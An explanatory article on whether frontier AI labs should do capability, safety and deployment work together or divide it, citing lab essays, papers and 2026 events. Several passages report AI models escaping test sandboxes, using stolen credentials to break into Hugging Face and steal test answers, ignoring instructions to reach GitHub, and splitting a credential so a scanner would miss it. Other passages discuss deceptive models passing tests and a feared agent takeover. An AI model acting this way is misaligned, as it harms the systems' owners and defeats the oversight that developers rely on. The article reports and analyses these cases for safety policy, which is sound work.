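# Whether a frontier AI developer should do capability, safety and deployment work itself or leave parts of it to others

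## The work of a frontier AI developer and the ways to divide it

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They try to make their models more able (capability research), study how to make them behave as intended (safety research), and put them to use (deployment). A combined lab does all three itself. Under specialisation, different organisations do different parts of the work. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about which arrangement is safer. Their disagreement affects where safety researchers choose to work, and whether a company founded out of concern for safety should train frontier models at all.

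### The three kinds of work

Capability research is any work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train and run. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust during training until the model's output improves. A typical project starts with one researcher's idea for a better training method. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its research staff work, researchers then write tests to measure whether the idea helps, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the idea into a main training run if it succeeds. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

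Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, find out whether they do, and limit the harm when they do not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task. Researchers build a sealed-off copy of a lab's working environment, instruct a model to sabotage experiments there or plant a hidden flaw in the code, and count how often the lab's monitoring catches it. The count shows what the monitoring can detect, but not whether a model would attempt sabotage without being instructed to.

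Deployment means putting a model to use, by releasing it to customers or using it inside the company. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that staff at frontier labs do. An everyday example of deployment work, from its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), is keeping the service that answers customers stable and fast, and restoring it when it fails.

Use inside the company belongs in the definition because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended while it works on the company's own systems. OpenAI disclosed an incident of the last kind in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,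 and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI now describes its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse at scale once customers do.

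### Shared staff, computing power and models

The three kinds of work draw on the same people, chips and models, so they are awkward to separate. Chan and colleagues treat capability and safety research as branches of one activity. In both, researchers choose ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. An engineer who can keep a large experiment running is useful to either branch. Epoch AI's list also sorts tasks by stage of work, and groups monitoring training runs with serving customers.

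Capability, safety and deployment work compete most directly for computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab as dividing one growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Anthropic published figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the single week of July 13 to 20, and that research led by AI systems took about 12 percent.

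A safety rule can also shift compute between projects without reducing the total. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI took this as a sign that researchers had found other uses for the compute. Safety measures also use compute themselves. Constantin estimates that the monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

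Safety researchers study the models that capability researchers build, and they now do some of this work while the models are still being built. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. An outside organisation could do this kind of work only if it were part of the training process.

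### How Anthropic sorts its research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides research more finely than a simple split between capability and safety. Its "capabilities" category covers research that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, such as work on more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish this work because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities.

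"Alignment capabilities" are new training methods that make a system more helpful, honest and harmless. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, so training depends less on human ratings. The remaining category, "alignment science", studies whether systems really are aligned and how far the training methods can be trusted. It includes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal calculations into steps a person can follow. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which looks for holes in them.

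Most of the argument is about alignment capabilities, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. The method makes models better behaved and easier to sell, and safety researchers have long debated whether it was really safety research. Anthropic holds that it was, because Constitutional AI and other later techniques built on it.

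Anyone who wants to move safety research out of the labs or limit capability research has to decide how to classify such methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs shift compute away from capability research and let auditors check the shift. Dean and Larsen needed a separate supplement to define which activities count.

### Four ways to hand work over

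The most thorough division leaves capability research and deployment with the lab and gives safety research to other organisations. Those organisations would develop the methods for training and testing a safe model. The lab would still need some safety staff of its own, if only to apply those methods.

A more modest arrangement keeps the research in the lab and gives outsiders the testing and auditing. Parts of this already exist. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research have worked on testing models before release, and Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, backs stronger public institutions for the same purpose. METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient, because it comes too late to catch a model that misbehaves in training or internal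 use. It recommends that labs test a model before their own staff use it widely, if not earlier.

Alternatively, a safety-minded organisation that could build frontier models might choose to study other developers' models instead. It could do this by agreement with a lab, or use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study. Unlike in the first arrangement, the safety-minded organisation changes its own plans and no lab has to give anything up. Anthropic chose to build frontier models because it believes that safety researchers need to have their own.

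A lab can also go on building models while it delays products or leaves them to other companies. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but prioritised safety research over public release, and began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Axios reporting from November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, on anxious debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from theft, misuse by staff, or a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in.

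The possible takers differ a good deal in what they could take:

- Independent non-profits, such as METR, can test models and judge how a lab manages risk.
- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can do similar testing as public bodies.
- Universities can work on questions that need no privileged access. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied how labs might divide their compute with a mathematical model and a simulation, and used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the code.
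- Specialised companies can take over parts of deployment. OpenAI separates inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. Hugging Face is a company of the hosting kind.
- Rival labs have frontier models, chips and safety staff already. Google DeepMind, for example, has its own head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. A rival also has an obvious commercial interest in whatever it learns.

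### Three positions and four disputed questions

Some argue that one company should do capability, safety and deployment work together, because safety research needs the newest models and the company that builds and sells them is best placed to study them and apply what it finds. Others want safety research done by organisations with no frontier product to sell, because they expect competition to distort a company's judgement about its own models. A third group argues that safety-minded organisations should give up frontier capability work, or at least early products, because these add to the race that makes AI dangerous.

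Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- How fast do a lab's methods, findings and model abilities spread to its competitors? If this diffusion is quick, a careful lab's capability research also speeds up the careless ones.
- Can researchers make models safer without also making them more capable or more marketable?
- Can outsiders get deep enough access to frontier models to do safety research as well as a lab's own staff?
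- Does safety research keep its share of staff, compute and influence when the company around it is competing for customers and money?

The answers may not all favour one side. Someone could believe both that outsiders will never get adequate access and that safety will lose out inside a competing company. To that person, neither the combined lab nor the outside institute would look adequate.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

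AI systems now do part of the research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November 2026 figures for its agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Use of agents is climbing steeply, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which measures usage by what it would cost a paying customer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

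This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, and that matters for how the work is divided. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If so, a safety institute that has to wait for public releases would work with weaker tools than the lab it is trying to keep up with. Chan and colleagues worry that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities, because it is harder to measure, and a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look like a success. This worry applies to combined labs as well.

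Research leaders share some of this unease. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as OpenAI was publishing evidence that AI was speeding up its own work (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

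Pachocki had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in late July, soon after the Hugging Face incident became public. Its 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to pace automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up.

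The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option to slow down, but not a pause. The statement does not simply set staff against management. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

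The statement does not mention who should do safety research, but its central premise is that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If this is right, a lab that gives up capability work cannot expect its rivals to follow, and a lab that does both capability and safety work will find it hard to hold back a model when its own safety researchers ask for more time. The signatories differ on where to begin. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

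## The case for doing all three in one organisation

Anthropic made the fullest case for a combined lab in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023. It argued that safety researchers must experiment on AI systems, that the most important experiments need large models, and that a company has to build such models itself to study them properly. It added that the company must also know how to put the results into working systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defended parts of this argument, and the labs have given further reasons to sell what they build.

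### Why safety research might need large models

Anthropic starts from the view that scientists and engineers seldom make fast progress without close contact with what they study. There are too many possible AI systems, and too many ways for them to fail, for anyone to work through them by theory alone. Its example is from the history of neural networks, the type of program used in modern AI models. Researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that training might get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change can improve although better ones exist. Meanwhile, they were surprised to find that adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make gross mistakes, were common.

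None of this requires a frontier lab by itself, and Anthropic concedes that in a different world small models might do. It gives four reasons why they will not do in this one:

- Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Nobody can study deceptive planning in a model too weak to plan.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI needs a model that can criticise its own answers, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, needs models that can argue.
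- The aim is to make future models safe, so researchers have to learn how each method's results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could supply it.

These reasons are not equally strong. It is hard to deny that researchers need to see how methods change with scale, but they could learn much of this from a series of models that stopped a little short of the frontier. The hope of producing convincing evidence of danger depends on the danger appearing in a laboratory first.

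Anthropic's own research plans also suggest that some safety work can begin on small models. To study deception, it proposed deliberately training small models that could do little harm to be deceptive, and it ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. Its interpretability researchers had their early successes with small language models, including finding a mechanism that seems to drive much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. Researchers use large models later, to check whether such findings still hold.

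Anthropic said in a footnote that it had to develop models internally because a safety group with only ordinary customer access to someone else's large model cannot do interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or reinforcement learning.

OpenAI expressed a similar view the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company called discussing safety and capabilities separately a false dichotomy, and wrote that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This is testimony from people who had access to the most capable models, and neither company compared its results with what the same researchers might have achieved on older ones.

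### What the early models could teach

Anthropic's chief executive has since weakened part of the 2023 argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) explained that he had seen little sense in calls to pause AI in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

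This fits the claim that the worst dangers appear only in systems close to human ability, but it fits much less well with using that claim to justify building frontier models in 2023. If researchers could learn little about the most important dangers from the best models of the day, Anthropic did not need those models to study those dangers. Amodei was writing about a pause, not the value of his company's early research, which included Constitutional AI. But on his account, those years mainly gave Anthropic a place at the frontier by the time the models became worth studying.

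In 2023, the need for better evidence was a reason to build a bigger model. But if, as Amodei believes, current models already hold more insight than researchers can extract in a year or two, safety research needs the next one much less. He therefore wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

People outside the labs benefit from the same change. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a conversation at Stanford that everyone can now use roughly what the frontier labs have, a few months later (McDowell 2026). Outside researchers are therefore no longer limited to experimenting on much simpler models, though they can't necessarily look inside the newer ones or retrain them.

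### Staying close to the frontier

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, thinks the alternative of waiting to start until models became informative would fail. He explains why in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account of what Anthropic or a similar developer has to get done.

Bowman divides the future into three periods. In the first, the best models cannot yet replace people. In the second, they can do any job that a person could do remotely, including AI research. In the third, they are broadly superhuman, and a lab that has not solved the central safety problems by then probably could not recover from a major mistake. The second period therefore matters a great deal, and it may be short, since automated research could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. In that period, a lab would use AI systems with roughly human research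 ability to help align their successors. It could also, for the first time, study models that resemble the ones it is worried about.

A lab that had dropped out of the race would have neither. Bowman therefore calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" during the first period, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. He lists four ways a lab could fall behind: too little compute, a botched training run, a missed change in the dominant method, or a series of missed smaller improvements. The lab would lose most of its chance to contribute if any of these happened.

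Bowman's version of the argument holds despite Amodei's remark about bacteria, because it does not depend on what researchers could learn from early models. Experience with large training runs builds up over years, and a newcomer cannot easily buy it at the last moment. But the argument gives a lab a reason to keep racing at every stage, since the decisive period always lies ahead, and every other lab that cares about safety can reason the same way. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, saw this happening between OpenAI and Anthropic and was "quite scared" by it. The commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front. This account is second-hand, but such a strategy would be a coherent way to limit the harm from racing.

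Bowman's brake is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under it, the company tests how much harm a model could do without safeguards, and pauses deployment or further scaling if it cannot show that its safeguards are good enough. He wanted Anthropic to prepare its finances and staff for a pause, because an unprepared company might not survive one. He also warned against rules so strict that they force a clearly unwarranted pause, which would cost a great deal and damage the company's credibility. A lab whose whole plan depends on keeping up will be especially worried about unwarranted pauses.

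OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the same argument for being at the cutting edge, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but it sets a more radical limit on racing. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise answers the worry about endless racing because it makes the lab's own place at the frontier dispensable. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a newer company statement, does not repeat it. He writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

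### Building findings into real systems

Anthropic also held that safety research is not enough by itself, and that an organisation needs the practical knowledge to build the latest findings into real systems as quickly as possible. This is an argument against a separate safety institute, because a published method protects nobody until engineers make it work in a training run or a product.

Safety methods also need to be practical for wide release. In *The Checklist*, Bowman considers a lab that has made an AI research assistant safe only for in-house use under close expert supervision. He thinks this would leave the lab in a delicate position, since it would soon want to release similar systems widely. He therefore asks for methods that are reasonably efficient and general, and rejects any that depend on elaborate restrictions or constant expert attention.

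Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses on protections that fit easily into the current training pipeline, because AGI might arrive very soon and developers could put such protections in place at short notice. It also assumes that general capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, a protection designed for today's pipeline has a fair chance of working on the next model. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) similarly describes safeguards that run from development through deployment to monitoring and repair after launch.

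Researchers who design methods for a lab's pipeline have to know it well, and outsiders often don't, partly because labs such as Anthropic keep details secret. But this argument supports something narrower than doing all three kinds of work in one lab, because some of the methods that a lab's engineers adapt could be developed elsewhere.

### Easy, intermediate and hopeless cases

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the problem is. It planned for a range of possibilities and called the result a portfolio.

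| Scenario | What would be true | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and perhaps shift towards policy |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
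| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and raise the alarm so that institutions can prevent its development |

For a nearly hopeless case, the company mentioned putting everyone's efforts into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. It expected to do the most good in the intermediate cases.

Critics of the essay noticed that Anthropic would be building frontier models in all three scenarios. If the problem is very hard, a lab that scales up to gather evidence may create the danger it wants to warn about. Anthropic itself expected larger models to change suddenly and unpredictably. Its critics thought it should therefore stop before training a larger model, find out why abilities appear when they do, and show that it could understand and control the models it already had.

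As Anthropic acknowledged, the pessimistic case might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test by behaving as its testers want. A lab could then keep getting reassuring results and keep scaling.

Anthropic's main answer was interpretability. If researchers can read a model's internal calculations, they may be able to tell an honest model from one that is pretending to be honest. The company called this distinction nearly impossible to draw by other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Defenders can add that simple safety methods have to exist before anyone can discover how they break. In that essay, Anthropic also promised to commit publicly to training models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The 2023 plan did not specify what finding would make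 the company conclude it was in a pessimistic scenario.

Events in 2026 give some idea of how such an alarm might work. Amodei said that the Hugging Face break-in and the faster pace of AI research since the summer persuaded him to call for slower progress. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. So the head of a combined lab did respond to evidence from frontier models, but that evidence came from an accident at a competitor, and he asked for slower progress, not a halt. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

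### What deployment adds

The argument so far does not require customers. A lab could build and study frontier models without selling anything if somebody paid for the computers. OpenAI (2025) described its own experience of this funding problem in a letter to California's attorney general about its corporate structure. Its founders chose a non-profit in 2015, knowing that safe and beneficial AGI would need significant funding, and a 2019 transaction changed that arrangement. By April 2026, Altman was acknowledging that it looks odd to buy huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small. His justification was the hope of spreading prosperity widely, with no mention of safety research. Bowman is more direct about the commercial motive. He wants Anthropic to release its systems widely partly to keep itself "viable as a business".

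Google DeepMind has a rich parent, but Hassabis told Fortune in 2026 that commercial success is vital for the company to keep offering the public free resources such as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Commercial demands have also changed the organisation. According to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*, DeepMind worked autonomously within Google for years until the AI race pushed it into a central product role, and Google reorganised its leadership to turn research into products faster.

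Deployment also produces evidence about safety and misuse. OpenAI began giving developers access to its models in June 2020. Two years later, its *Language model safety and misuse* reported that the company had learned far more about both from deployment than it could have from research alone. Misuse often differed from what its staff had feared most, and they found flaws in the existing tests.

In 2025 OpenAI turned this experience into a general principle it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, weaker systems are mainly a chance to practise caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, people learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI accepted that whether people judged the release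 of ChatGPT harmful or useful depended on which view they held.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind trust that lessons from one model will carry over to the next, but Anthropic wanted large models partly because they differ from smaller ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. Both can be true if overall ability grows smoothly while particular skills appear abruptly. In that case, the lessons are least reliable for the new skills, which may be the dangerous ones.

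OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed example. In mid-2026 the company gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, it told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public instructions for the task said to submit them to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, and spent an hour finding a hole in its closed environment so that it could reach GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it.

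OpenAI's existing tests had missed this sort of behaviour. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier. Many safeguards also checked one action at a time, although a series of acceptable actions can add up to something no user would approve. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that tracks each job from start to finish and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff.

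This is good evidence that using a model reveals failures that tests miss, and that a lab with researchers, engineers and users in the same organisation can respond within weeks. It is much weaker evidence for selling models, because the users were OpenAI's own employees.

Labs also argue that deployment prepares the public and its lawmakers. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that gradual releases give people and institutions time to experience the technology and put rules in place while the stakes are fairly low. The company said it would change course significantly if the harms of release, including a faster and less safe race, outweighed the benefits. Euronews (2026) found the idea of gradual release more prominent in Altman's principles than in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Under those newer principles, society has to "contend with" each new level of ability and work out the best path forward.

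Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AI regulation must adapt quickly, and that the leading labs should probably inform it because they see what is happening first-hand. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test frontier models before release. The labs would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own so that developers could not tune their models to pass. This second stage also addresses the objection that companies would be helping to design the tests for products they sell.

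### The race to the top

The 2023 essay did not cover how any of this would affect other companies. In his published notes, *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak complains that the company never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, funders and staff would resist the strong incentives to speed up.

Amodei answers the first complaint with the "race to the top", his name for competition that pushes companies to match one another's safety practices. In his latest account of it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can then adopt, and that its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He adds that responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to copy them. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before someone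 else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. If a candidate joins Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it usually happens without anyone directing it.

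The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way, and a company can be interested in X without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but cautions that candidates who want to work at Anthropic may mention X to show that they fit in, which could give other companies a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. He still expects the effects to be generally good.

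Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also accelerates the whole field, by an amount that depends on how fast its methods reach competitors. In a footnote, he adds that a company that is behind can still pursue a race to the top, but with less influence.

Mowshowitz bases his main objection on these two admissions. He argues that if a company can set an example from second or joint first place, it does not have to lead the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). By running both races, it encourages its competitors to run both as well. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so this looks to him like a bad trade-off. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the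 right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

The argument then depends on how much influence a lab would lose by dropping back and how much time the field would gain. Amodei estimates neither. Since he now wants the whole frontier to move more slowly, the company that insists on leading should have to justify doing so.

A recent case shows how hard such influence is to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. By November it had begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei's theory predicts this sequence, but the sequence does not show that Anthropic's example caused the recommendation.

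Hassabis is less confident that setting an example can overcome competition. He told his Stanford audience that the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each would be better off if all were careful, but any lab that takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to one that does not. Given a free choice, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. Leading scientists would have tested each step and criticised one another's ideas, and the public would have received specialised systems such as AlphaFold along the way. AGI might have taken ten years longer. His ideal keeps capability and safety research together, but without a commercial race in general-purpose products.

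Copying a practice also helps only if it works when people who do not believe in it carry it out. Bowman proposes checking Anthropic's RSP against what he calls the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting that AI poses catastrophic risks. The test supposes that another developer adopts the policy word for word and puts a sceptic in charge of it. A well-written policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make its failures obvious to everyone. Bowman doubts that the RSP could pass unless companies defer to outside bodies on their most important safety decisions. He considers the shortage of trusted outside bodies the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot directly address. Anthropic cannot fill the gap itself because these bodies must have no conflicts of interest with the companies they judge.

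## The case for placing safety research with other organisations

Bowman wants labs to defer to independent bodies on their most important safety decisions but to keep the research in-house. Others want outside organisations to do much of the research too. They argue that a company is a poor judge of a model it profits from, that it neglects safety work that doesn't improve its products, and that some dangers appear only once a model reaches its users. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without the others.

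### Judging one's own product

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every frontier company spends too little on safety because falling behind competitors is so damaging. He does not accuse his former colleagues of carelessness. He writes that many of them are terrified by the risks of what they are building, and that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. He says the researchers feel trapped because they may contribute to enormous harm by staying, but less conscientious people may replace them if they quit. He thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

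Benton thinks that merely holding AI progress at its present pace might be a win. He is optimistic that engineers can build the technical means to do this. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk breaking antitrust law, and the political will is missing. He doubts it will appear while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He therefore puts independent assessors early in his plan, and hopes they can change the companies' incentives by showing that outside checks are possible. He also wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are growing, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders verify that their safety frameworks meet a minimum standard.

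This is one well-placed insider's testimony, without figures on what any lab spends. It also supports moving model evaluation out of the labs much more than it supports moving research. Benton does not propose that METR invent better training methods. Others who worry about the same risks have reached the opposite conclusion about where to work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a large funder of outside safety research after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude.

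A company may also have reasons not to look for problems. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that research into how a product could be dangerous can create evidence against its maker. If an accident follows, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because the research would show that it knew of the risk. They also expect companies to prefer writing their own safety tests to having others write them. Some of these tests will be better as a result, since insiders know technical details that outsiders cannot see, but a company could also design a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass.

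A lab also has good reason to look for flaws that could embarrass it in front of customers, because a serious accident would damage its reputation and sales. OpenAI looked for such flaws in its long-running model and published the results. Independent research probably matters most when a finding would delay a launch or invite regulation, because the company is then worse off for having found it.

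Independent graders do not always have independent evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment with a broader set of tests. But some of the evidence for these grades comes from a survey in which companies describe their own whistleblowing policies, outside testing and safety teams.

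### Work that companies have little reason to do

A company could judge its own models perfectly and still study only the safety problems that affect its business. Other organisations would then have a comparative advantage in the remaining problems and would do the most good by working on them. Delaney and colleagues tried to identify those problems.

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" reviews 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The review assigns each paper to the single topic that best fits its title and abstract. Because companies leave some research unpublished, it also considers whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products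 more useful, and uses these incentives to predict where the labs would put more effort.

| Topic | What researchers do | Lab papers, out of 80 | 2024 forecast for the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | Steady |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can follow | 19 | Steady |
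| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Steady |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Steady |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make it easier to detect when a model's answers misstate what it has learned | 3 | Some growth |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Some growth |
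| Safety by design | Build AI on different foundations, for example with mathematical proofs of safety | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Model organisms | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what goes wrong when several AI systems interact | 0 | Continued neglect |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developer | 0 | Some growth |

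Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. Commercial motives easily explain the research on human feedback, because feedback training quickly makes a chatbot much more helpful. They explain the interpretability research less well. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that the company's history and values explained them better than profit did.

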